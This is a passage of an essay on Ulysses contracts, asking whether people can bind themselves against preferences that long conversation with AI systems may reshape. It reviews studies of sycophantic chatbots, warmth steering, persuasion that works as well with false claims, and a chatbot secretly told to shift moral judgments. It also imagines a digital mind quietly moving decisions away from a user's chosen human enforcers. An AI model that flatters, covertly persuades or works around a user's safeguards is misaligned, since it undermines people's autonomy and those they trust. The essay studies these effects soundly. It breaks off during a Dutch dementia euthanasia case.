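# Ulysses contracts and advance precommitment against preferences shaped by digital minds

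## What a Ulysses contract is, and why digital minds raise the question

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others now to hold them to a choice later, even if they then object. Ulysses is the Latin name of Odysseus, the hero of Greek epic who had his crew tie him to a mast. Some psychiatric patients use such contracts to ask for treatment that they expect to refuse once they fall ill, and some political theorists see a constitution as a similar contract that a people makes to guard against its own later moods. The contract is one form of precommitment, or self-binding, which means acting now to block, penalize or delay a later choice so that an earlier one takes effect.

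Ulysses contracts may have a new use now that people talk with AI systems. If talking with such a system over a long period can change what a person wants, someone who foresees the change might want to protect a choice they make today from the wishes they will have in two or ten years. Whether a Ulysses contract could do that, and whether it should, depends first on how such a contract works.

### The Sirens episode

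In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (in the 1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, two singers whose island his ship must pass. Men who come near without knowing the danger and hear them never get home, and their bones lie heaped in the Sirens' meadow. Circe tells Odysseus to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope.

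Odysseus did not have to listen to the Sirens, since he could have put wax in his own ears too and passed the island just as safely. The ropes let him hear the song and still get home. The Dickinson College Commentaries describe Circe's advice as a way of experiencing the Sirens' power without penalty. Similarly, people who want nothing from a digital mind can often leave it alone, so self-binding is for those who want what it offers but are wary of what it may do to them.

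The Sirens offer Odysseus knowledge. They call him by name and tell him that a man who stops to listen goes away wiser, because they know all that the Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and everything that happens on earth. In Homer, Odysseus reports only that his heart wanted to listen, though later retellings often have the song drive men mad. He signals to the crew with his eyebrows because, as the Dickinson College Commentaries explain, he has no free hand. They row on, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

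Every Ulysses contract has the same five parts as this one. The earlier choice is to hear the song and still go home. The binding is the rope. The trigger, the condition that brings the binding into force, is the approach to the island, and Odysseus's begging is a further trigger for tighter knots. The enforcers, who hold the later self to the earlier choice, are the crew. ("Earlier self" and "later self" are shorthand for Odysseus before the song and during it, and don't imply that he is two people.) The release comes when the ship has left the singing behind. The contract is rather well drafted, because the crew can judge the trigger and the release by looking at the island and never have to ask Odysseus whether he is himself again.

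### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the episode a standard case in the theory of rational choice. A perfectly rational sailor would listen and sail on. Ulysses cannot trust himself to do that, but he knows it, and he reaches the same end by an indirect route. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions, works through the five conditions that Elster set for an act to count as self-binding, mostly with the help of smokers and pill bottles. In plain words they are these:

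1. The person acts now in order to make it likelier that they will carry out another decision later. A smoker who refuses to buy another pack passes. A smoker who forgets her pack at home fails, though she may smoke just as little that day.
2. If the act changes which options will be open later, the new set must not contain all the old ones. Saving money fails, because the saver gives something up now only to have more to choose from afterwards. Asking a pharmacist to hand out a few pills at a time passes.
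3. The act must set some process going in the outside world. Steeling oneself fails. Elster calls it a decision to decide and expects little of it, since a person whose willpower has failed before has good reason to think it will fail again.
4. Taking the binding step must be easier than the later act would have been without it. A smoker who allows herself slightly fewer cigarettes each week passes. If she takes up a gym regime to build her willpower, and the regime demands as much willpower as quitting, she fails.
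5. The binding must be something that the person does, and merely leaving things as they are is not enough. An adult who has never departed from what her parents taught her has not bound herself to it. Elster's reason is that wanting to stay in a state is poor evidence that one would have freely entered it.

Elster's second condition can be read strictly or loosely. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, reads it as requiring the options left after the binding to be a proper subset of those that would otherwise have been open later, so at least one option has to go. Rothwell takes a similar line and denies that moving the pills to another room is self-binding, because they stay within easy reach. But the wording that Rothwell quotes from Elster is looser. It requires only that, if the act changes the set of options, the new set must not include every option that would otherwise have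 been open. That allows a binding that removes no options but makes one harder or slower to take. The looser reading suits Ulysses contracts better, since an enforcer can often only stall a request or make it awkward to repeat.

A Ulysses contract always involves at least one other person, which none of the five conditions mentions, so it is more complicated than someone binding only himself. In the preface to his second book on the subject, Elster (2000) remarks that Ulysses tied himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. By then, Elster had come to doubt that constitutions are mainly self-binding. The rowers gave up hearing the song and did the rowing because their captain had told them of a danger.

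### Resolutions, promises and paternalism

A resolution is the closest concept to a binding, and Verbeek distinguishes the two with a modern retelling of the Ulysses story. Ulysses leaves his office in Troy for the suburb of Ithaca, where Penelope is keeping dinner warm, and has to walk past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He might fear weakness of will and expect to go in against his better judgment. Or he might foresee that once his friends call out to him, he will sincerely prefer the bar to dinner, with no lapse of reason. Elster would treat both cases alike and have him take another street. For Elster, preferring something means choosing it when it is available, so nobody can act against their current preference.

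Verbeek rejects that idea of preference. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, he argues that deciding to go home is adopting a plan, and that plans work by making us less likely to reconsider unless we learn something new. A decision can therefore give Ulysses a reason to keep walking even if nothing forces him to. It doesn't prevent him from going into the bar, though we can fault him if he does.

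This is a fair defence of resolutions, though I doubt it would comfort someone worried about a digital mind.

A system that talks with a person every day keeps giving them new information, and each piece gives them a reason to reconsider a resolution. A binding, unlike a resolution, holds even if the person no longer accepts the reasons for it.

Verbeek also describes a case in which people should not bind themselves. Mark, who is 11, finds girls repellent and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. He can predict that he will change, but he has no reason to distrust the judgment of the 16-year-old he will become, because what is good for him will have changed too. His later interest in girls will be a legitimate change of mind, meaning that he will have reached the new preference in a way that gives it authority over the old one. A Ulysses contract therefore needs a reason to distrust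 the later judgment beyond the prediction that it will differ.

A promise differs from both because it gives someone else a claim. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that a promise expresses a resolution and that resolving already commits a person, all else being equal. The person who receives a promise can ordinarily release the promiser. Odysseus has to prevent this because the arrangement protects him, yet he will also ask to be let off. He therefore tells the crew beforehand to disregard his waiver.

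The crew's refusal to untie Odysseus would look like paternalism to anyone who didn't know he had asked for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes that it will improve their welfare. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thinks the crew are on fairly sound ground because Odysseus asked for this treatment. He may say that he has changed his mind, but "it is just such changes that he wished to guard against". That answer works if his earlier consent is the one that counts, which Odysseus disputes once he hears the song.

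Dworkin also quotes a passage from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher of liberty, that supports the opposite view. Mill presumed that people judge their own interests best, but made an exception for someone who decides irrevocably now what will be good for them at a distant date. His presumption covers judgments based on present personal experience, but not those that people form before the experience and refuse to reverse after it. Anyone who writes a directive about digital minds before living alongside one is in the position Mill describes.

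### Digital minds, shaped preferences and Ana

Writers use "digital mind" in a narrow and a wide sense. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) use it to mean computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 experts in their survey put the chance of such systems at 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100, though the sample may lean towards people who already take the idea seriously. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use the term more broadly and hold only that some digital minds might be sentient. In the wide sense, a digital mind is an AI system that can pursue aims and interact with people as a mind does, whether or not it is conscious. This is the useful sense for questions of influence, because people may need to precommit against a system's influence even if the system feels nothing.

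A standing choice is a settled decision that a person or society holds now and wants to keep in force. A shaped preference is one that a digital mind's influence produced or altered, whether for better or worse. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology and economics to argue that people construct their preferences through interaction with tools, institutions and one another. If that is right, the standing choice also came from earlier influences, perhaps a parent or a bad experience with a bank, and a shaped preference may be a legitimate change of mind.

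Kanwal and Tran also sort preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. In the usual examples of self-binding, a higher layer conflicts with a lower one, as when a smoker's plan to quit conflicts with an urge to smoke. Most onlookers will side with the plan. But a digital mind might also influence the higher layers, such as whom a person trusts or what sort of life they think suits them, and then it is much less obvious which side an onlooker should take.

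Suppose Ana signs a directive keeping decisions about her medical care and money with her sister and an old friend. She asks both of them to hold to this even if she later tells them otherwise. After talking with a digital mind every day for two years, she asks them to hand both sets of decisions over to it. She is calm and understands what she is asking. Her reasons are that the digital mind knows her history better than they do and has more patience with paperwork.

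Ana's directive records an earlier choice and names two people to enforce it, and her request triggers it. The directive has no release clause, and it binds her only to the extent that those two people are willing to say no.

### Four differences from the myth

As far as Homer tells us, the Sirens didn't change their song because Ulysses was bound, but a digital mind can adapt to the binding. After two years it very probably knows about Ana's directive, and the conversation can turn to what the wording leaves out. Perhaps it could draft the letters that her sister signs, or recommend a treatment that her sister then approves. Each step would comply with the directive while moving the real decision away from her sister. Kanwal and Tran model AI systems whose actions change both the world and the user's evaluations of it. A system that adjusts to whatever the user welcomes could gradually come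 to act in ways the directive doesn't cover, without anyone intending it.

The system can also influence the people who enforce the contract. Ana's sister may consult the same system, or a similar one, possibly about Ana. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which autonomous agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall, so even simple programs can change how a group behaves. When a whole society wants to bind itself, the enforcers come from the same population that the systems influence. Bostrom and Shulman warn that important social values may be fragile when AI shapes how culture changes.

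Wax is the obvious remedy, but a crew who cannot hear the Sirens cannot hear Odysseus either. If he had spotted a rock ahead and tried to signal a warning, they would have thought he was enchanted and tied him tighter. Likewise, if Ana's enforcers shut out every influence on her behalf, they will also shut out her good reasons.

It is also hard to decide when Ana's binding should end. Odysseus stays tied up only until his ship is out of earshot, but the digital mind is part of Ana's daily life and, increasingly, everyone else's, so its influence may never stop. If she can be released only when it does, the precaution may become lock-in, a state in which an early preference stays in force whatever people later learn or want. A fixed end date avoids that, but Ana may be just as influenced on that date as she was the day before.

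Finally, the later self may be content and still never agree with the restraint. Once the crew untie him, Odysseus goes straight on to the next danger without complaint, and it is easy to read his silence as thanks. Dworkin gives weight to this kind of later agreement in the case of children, describing a parent's restraint as a wager that the child will come to see the point of it. But Ana may never see the point, and may live happily with the digital mind for the rest of her life while resenting her sister's refusals.

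Ana's happiness would not settle the matter, because virtually any scheme of education could go on until it produced its own justification, as Elster says in a remark on moral education that Rothwell quotes. But the same doubt applies to the binding. If her sister held firm for ten years and Ana grew used to it, Ana's eventual gratitude would prove no more than her contentment does now.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) writes that he likes to ask graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The shipmates had a goddess's warning, which Ulysses passed on before the singing began. Ana's sister has only what Ana told her two years ago and what Ana is telling her today.

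## Evidence that conversation with AI changes what people want

Ana's sister might first ask whether two years of daily conversation with a digital mind can change whom a person trusts. If it can't, Ana's request is simply her latest decision, and her directive has nothing to guard against. The longest trials lasted only about four weeks and used chatbots that are now out of date, but some measured almost exactly what Ana has changed her mind about.

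### Whom people turn to

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned each person one of the two at random, and each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human.

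That is a gap of almost 25 percentage points, but talking with the AI does not seem to have caused most of it. About 68% of the people who talked with the AI had wanted an AI beforehand, so as a group their preference hardly changed. Among those who talked with a human, about 62% had wanted an AI beforehand. Five minutes with a stranger seems to have changed more minds than five minutes with a chatbot, although the comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions.

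Ana, who first chose her sister and her friend, most resembles the people who asked for a human and were given the AI. They were more likely to choose an AI next time than people who asked for a human and got one, even though they rated their conversation as no more empathetic or enjoyable than other participants rated theirs with strangers. But after five minutes their opinion of AI had changed, and they considered it about as emotionally supportive as the people who had wanted an AI from the start did before their conversations.

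An answer given straight after a chat may reflect a passing mood, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked people to use ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, and they analysed data from 981 of them. Chance decided whether a person received personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a human. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The three groups differed a good deal:

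| Topic of conversation | Would choose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjustment for people's starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI on day 28 were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the free-choice group. The free-choice result matters for Ana, who values her digital mind partly for its patience with paperwork. The preference for AI rose by 9.5 points in that group, even though fewer than a tenth of its conversations counted as emotional support.

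The trial had no group that stayed away from chatbots, though the non-personal group serves much the same purpose. Well under half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys, so the figures describe people who keep up a daily habit. The trial also recorded only what participants said they would do, and did not check whether they called their friends less often.

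Ana's friends might not notice such a shift, because she might still see them as often. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of sycophancy, an AI system's habit of affirming whatever the user thinks. In the longest, some of the 1,364 US adults discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, and the rest were not assigned one. The sycophantic group became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask close friends and family. The remaining gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. But the sycophantic group spent no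 less time with other people than the neutral group did.

A shorter experiment in the same series suggests an explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. If Ana comes to feel this way about her sister, she may stop consulting her about decisions long before she asks to change the directive.

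Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, because uncritical support does the most harm in such cases. Everyday use might have weaker effects. Their chatbots also forgot each conversation once it ended, and a chatbot that remembers its user might be more worrying. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user, and others knew nothing about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Five days is a short time to build up memories, but Ana probably shouldn't rely on a chatbot's lack of memory to protect her preferences.

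### Liking and wanting

Ana could also come to want the digital mind's company more without enjoying it more. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in gambling or heavy phone use, wanting can persist while liking fades.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the same split in people who talk with AI. They varied the warmth and sociability of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, by adding a learned pattern of numbers to its internal activations. The model's manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and sociable, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings, and had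 them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At the first session, people whose models were set to be warmer found them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than people with colder models found theirs. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the first group tired of the warmth and the second grew to like the colder models. But participants' desire for the conversations grew. Each week they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and these ratings rose by about 2 points a week, slightly faster with the warmer models. After four weeks, people with warmer models also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future nearly 6 points higher than people with colder models did. They were no better off emotionally or socially.

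About 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more, which is also how many friendships develop, but 23% came to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person comes to want the chatbot more while liking it less, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

People became most attached to a moderately warm model, and the warmest setting put them off. The median model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler than the most attractive setting, but Kirk and colleagues found that models were becoming warmer each year, perhaps because developers train them on reactions to short conversations, in which warmth appeals most.

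Kirk and colleagues also gave another 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. By then the warmer settings had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship. But people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so the comparison can't prove that repeated conversations caused the difference. Some of the sadness may also have been ordinary sadness at something ending, since most of the increase came in the final week, just before participants lost daily access.

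Wanting something is different from liking it, so Ana's sister can also ask whether Ana still enjoys the chatbot she wants to use more. An onlooker who judged only by behaviour would conclude that anyone who keeps going back to it simply prefers it.

### Beliefs about AI consciousness

Some standing choices concern digital minds themselves, such as a resolution never to support legal rights for them or leave them money. Such resolutions often rest on the belief that digital minds aren't beings who can benefit.

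Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversation could change people's beliefs about AI consciousness. People who talked with the warmer models rated AI as seeming more conscious, by 11 points out of 100. They also agreed more strongly, by almost 5 points, that AI systems really are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, though most participants still disagreed. In the single-session study, the difference in this second rating was under 1 point a month later, too small to distinguish from zero.

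Learning can hardly explain the gap. Everyone talked with the same underlying model, and the researchers set the dial at random, so its setting was no evidence about whether AI systems in general are conscious. Participants couldn't have known this and could have defended their new belief sincerely. We can't tell from the result which group ended up further from the truth, though, because the cold models may have made people too sceptical. The researchers also didn't check whether the belief lasted in the four-week group once the conversations stopped.

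### Opinions, moral judgments and values

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and humans, including champion debaters, argued for positions on UK policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems changed people's opinions more than any group of humans did. When the researchers questioned the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI had also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

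In an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The two experiments used different models, so their results don't form a single curve, but both suggest that the change fades over months and that a little of it remains. These results are hard to apply to Ana, who has had some 700 conversations, because Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or even increase it.

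Changes in moral judgment may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, under hidden instructions to lower high ratings and raise low ones. On a nine-point scale, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, neither average had moved back toward its original level.

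When people rate the same thing twice, their extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle, even without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this explanation, but the study had so few participants that the result needs repeating. It is still a little unnerving that participants had no warning from their own impressions, since they found the persuading chatbot no more convincing, and no less likeable, than a neutral one that discussed other things.

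A chatbot may shift people's priorities even if nobody has told it to persuade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 people to advise others on real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything. People who had talked with one still gave more weight afterwards to values centred on themselves, such as personal success, than to values centred on other people. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, and it almost vanished by the next task, which everyone did without AI.

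Here, the abstract values people expressed changed within minutes and soon changed back, although Kanwal and Tran count such values as the deepest layer of preference, which one might expect to change last. A decision Ana makes at the end of a long conversation may therefore reflect priorities she would not report later the same day.

### How much of the shift is learning

The people in the experiments by Shi and colleagues may have underrated chatbots until they tried one, just as a patient may come to prefer a new doctor after finding out that she is good. If so, their new preference is better informed than the old one, and a precommitment that overrode it would hold them to their earlier mistake.

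*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides some evidence that conversation with AI changes what people want. Conlon and Schwardmann set 1,500 people a range of decisions, from investing in a portfolio to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and they became more accurate on questions with a right answer. A more flattering version weakened the effect but did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann polled, 82.3% had expected the original chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

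A chatbot seems able to flatter people and inform them at the same time. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas in one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% chose a sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. The subject matter may explain the difference, since people with a personal dilemma often want comfort and people choosing a portfolio mostly want to get it right. Ana's request concerns both her money and her trust, so neither result fully applies to it. In the three-week trial, the shift towards AI advice was associated with feeling understood, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people had become more certain of their views.

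Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders changed more opinions when they packed more checkable claims into a conversation, and that false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. They may have felt better informed afterward, but whether they actually were better informed depended on which persuader they had talked to.

None of these trials can show how much of one person's change of mind came from learning and how much from other kinds of influence. Even a perfect measurement would not settle which changes of mind should be honored.

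### What a drafter can use

Ana's directive covers her medical care and her money, and none of these trials tested whether people would hand over control of either. They found changes in whom people confide in, whose advice they want and what they believe about AI, and those changes might well come before any handover. If the directive mentions only the final transfer of control, it may take effect late. Ana could also record whom she consults now about her health and finances, and ask her sister to raise it if that changes.

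She would do best to write all this before the daily conversations begin. Three or four weeks of conversation were enough to shift stated preferences, and Kirk and colleagues found that by the end of the first week, people had largely settled whether their model felt like a tool or a friend. If she has already started, pausing before she signs would let the shortest-lived effects wear off, though some effects of persuasion could remain for months.

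Her sister will need signs to watch for. Ana's opinion of the digital mind is a poor guide, because both Rahman et al. and Teng et al. found that people's impressions of a chatbot did not reveal its influence. Ana's conversations may be more useful, if she is willing to share them. In the 28-day trial, people were more likely to prefer AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or if they had often told it their problems, although people who were already warming to it may have confided in it more. Her sister could also notice whether Ana finds it tiring to explain things to her, says she has already talked a problem through, or asks for more of the digital mind's time while enjoying it less.

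Any of these could have an innocent cause, such as a sister who really is hard to talk to. The effects in the trials are also averages, and most are small. Ana's sister could judge better with an earlier record to compare. Before the first conversation, Ana could write down whom she would talk to about a personal problem, how much effort it takes to make her sister understand her, and whether she thinks AI systems feel anything. She could date the page and keep it with the directive, and her sister could ask her the same questions two years later.

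## Deciding whether the earlier choice should prevail

If Ana's sister asks the old questions again and gets different answers, she can tell from the dated page that Ana has changed. She still has to decide whether to follow Ana's earlier wishes or her current ones.

Ana signed the directive first, but that doesn't settle whether it should prevail, because in most of life the later decision counts. A new will replaces an old one, and a diner who ordered fish can switch to soup. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, treats this as the normal case. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer wants their winter preferences to decide the matter and tries to guess them. But a traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film may ask for a hotel room without a television so that he can't. Both planned ahead, so planning ahead can't be what entitles the traveller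 to defeat his later wish.

Schelling, an economist, also considered what might happen if the law enforced whichever vow came first. Dr Jekyll could bind Mr Hyde, but if Hyde reached the lawyer first, he could oblige Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Suppose Ana had never signed her directive and instead, after two years of daily conversation, signed one that put the digital mind in charge and told it to ignore any later wish for her sister's help. Two years after that, she wants her sister's help again. If the earlier choice always prevailed, the directive would still bind her, and few people who worry about shaped preferences would accept that. A defender of Ana's actual directive therefore needs some reason to side with the Ana who signed it other than that she signed first.

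### Ahab and the judge who takes sides

Schelling's lecture opens with a scene from an early sound film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith comes to burn the stump with a hot iron. Ahab knows what is about to happen and what an untreated wound would do to him, and he begs them in plain words not to do it. They ignore him, and afterwards he shows no sign of resenting them.

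Schelling first thought Ahab's case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards, but then he wondered what his thanks would prove. He would also be thankful if someone hurt another person to save his life, and that wouldn't make the act right. And if Ahab's other leg turned out to be infected, Ahab might want to take back his thanks in case the sailors did it again. Schelling concluded that he had no way to weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, even his own. He had only taken the side of the Ahab who wanted to live, while in no pain himself. He noticed the same bias in his views on alarm clocks, because he wrote only when he was awake and the self who might prefer to stay in bed had no say.

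Ana's sister is less impartial than the sailors were. The directive gives her a place in Ana's life, and Ana is asking her to give it up. She has also never had the conversations that changed Ana's mind. The old friend may be inclined to agree to Ana's request if he is tired of the paperwork. The digital mind can hardly judge the matter either, because the request would put it in control. The sister may still be right to refuse, but if the answer seems obvious to her, she should ask whether it would seem as obvious if Ana wanted to replace someone else.

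Ahab's case is also easier than Ana's because his plea lasts only about as long as the pain. Most of the people Schelling finds it easy to overrule are half asleep, drunk or panicking, and will soon recover. Ana is alert, and her new preference may last for the rest of her life. *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* discusses "competence-insensitive" agreements like hers, which override a later change of mind even when the person is competent to make it.

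Schelling suspects that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake in hard cases. He describes someone who pleads every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. Both selves may be authentic, in which case the task is to deal fairly with two claims. For Ana, a fair settlement might let the digital mind handle her bills while her sister keeps making the medical decisions. But some decisions can't be divided. If Ana needs an operation and her sister and the digital mind disagree about it, one of them has to have the final say.

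### A promise to an earlier self

One could argue that the later Ana has no claim at all because she is no longer the person who signed. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

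The Russian is of sound mind, so he would ordinarily be able to release his wife from her promise. A smoker who begs for a cigarette can't release a friend who promised to refuse, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, and Parfit puts Odysseus at the mast in the same class. The wife's promise still holds only if the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she made it to. Parfit thinks she could sensibly see it that way. On his view, a person's survival consists in continuing links of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker, much as a nation survives through continuing links between its people and institutions.

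Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that this reasoning undermines its own conclusion. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one gave away somebody else's inheritance, and Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another self by a promise. The wife has aged some twenty years too, so she may no longer be the self who promised. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some of his right to release her.

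The argument is even weaker for Ana. Only two years have passed, and she remembers signing the directive and why. She has changed her mind about whom to trust with her health and money, and perhaps about little else. If she were a new self, as a defender might insist, her sister would be running the affairs of a woman who had never asked her to. The Russian could defend his commitment as a way to protect the peasants, but Ana's directive is meant to protect Ana herself.

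### Values that outlast the ability to hold them

In dementia the earlier self has a stronger case, because the later person has lost abilities that the earlier one had. The best-known argument for obeying the earlier self comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). (The author of *Paternalism* is a different philosopher, Gerald Dworkin.) Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, set out its main steps:

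- People have experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding bad ones.
- They also have critical interests, which concern what they think makes their life good, such as a friendship or a project that is worth some discomfort.
- When the two conflict, critical interests come first.
- Someone with severe dementia can no longer reconsider their critical interests, so those they last held while competent still stand.

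Philosophers call the authority of such earlier decisions precedent autonomy. Dworkin accepted that respecting it could be harsh, as in the case of Margo, a woman with dementia whom a medical student remembered as one of the happiest people they had ever known. If Margo had asked in advance not to live on in that condition, Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the directive despite her happiness.

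*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes two influential replies. Rebecca Dresser holds that an incompetent patient's interests depend on what she can still experience and understand, so it is nonsense to say that privacy or dignity matters to the welfare of someone who can no longer grasp either. Dresser adds that people who sign directives may be wrong about what life with dementia will be like. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease have not lost as much as Dworkin assumes. They may be unable to judge their life as a whole, but they can still say why something is worth doing and feel pride or shame about it. Jaworska would treat them like anyone else whose values change, and go by the values they have now. In later work she extends this to people who can still care about something, even if they can't explain why.

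These three disagree about Margo, but their arguments all favour the later Ana. Dworkin's argument applies only if the person has not revoked the directive while competent, and Ana revokes hers by asking. Jaworska would let Ana's present values decide, since Ana can explain them. Dresser ties a patient's interests to her present abilities, and Ana has lost none of hers.

Dworkin's argument would apply to Ana only if her change were more like an illness than a conversion. Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, draws that distinction with the biblical story of Saul, who persecuted Christians until he became one and took the name Paul. Paul revoked Saul's values, so nobody should hold him to them. A person with dementia hasn't revoked their old values, which den Hartogh says have only disappeared over the horizon. Ana appears to have revoked hers, as Paul did.

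### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch courts had to decide how much an earlier wish counts when the person can no longer revoke it. In 2012 a woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel learned that she had Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and Mrs Cornel was determined to avoid the same end. She made a written request for euthanasia, to be carried out once she could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she revised the request. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) translates the new condition as "when I consider the time right".

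A year later her family doctor judged that she could no longer make that decision, and in March 2016 she entered a nursing home. She was often frightened and angry, cried a lot, and roamed the corridors at night looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked three times whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel never said yes, and once replied that this would be going too far.

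Arends consulted two independent physicians, who agreed that the case met the legal requirements. In April 2016 she slipped a sedative into Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what would follow, and then ended her life. Mrs Cornel, who was 74, half rose during the injection. Arends took the movement for a reflex. Buijsen writes that the family helped to hold Mrs Cornel down, while Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back.

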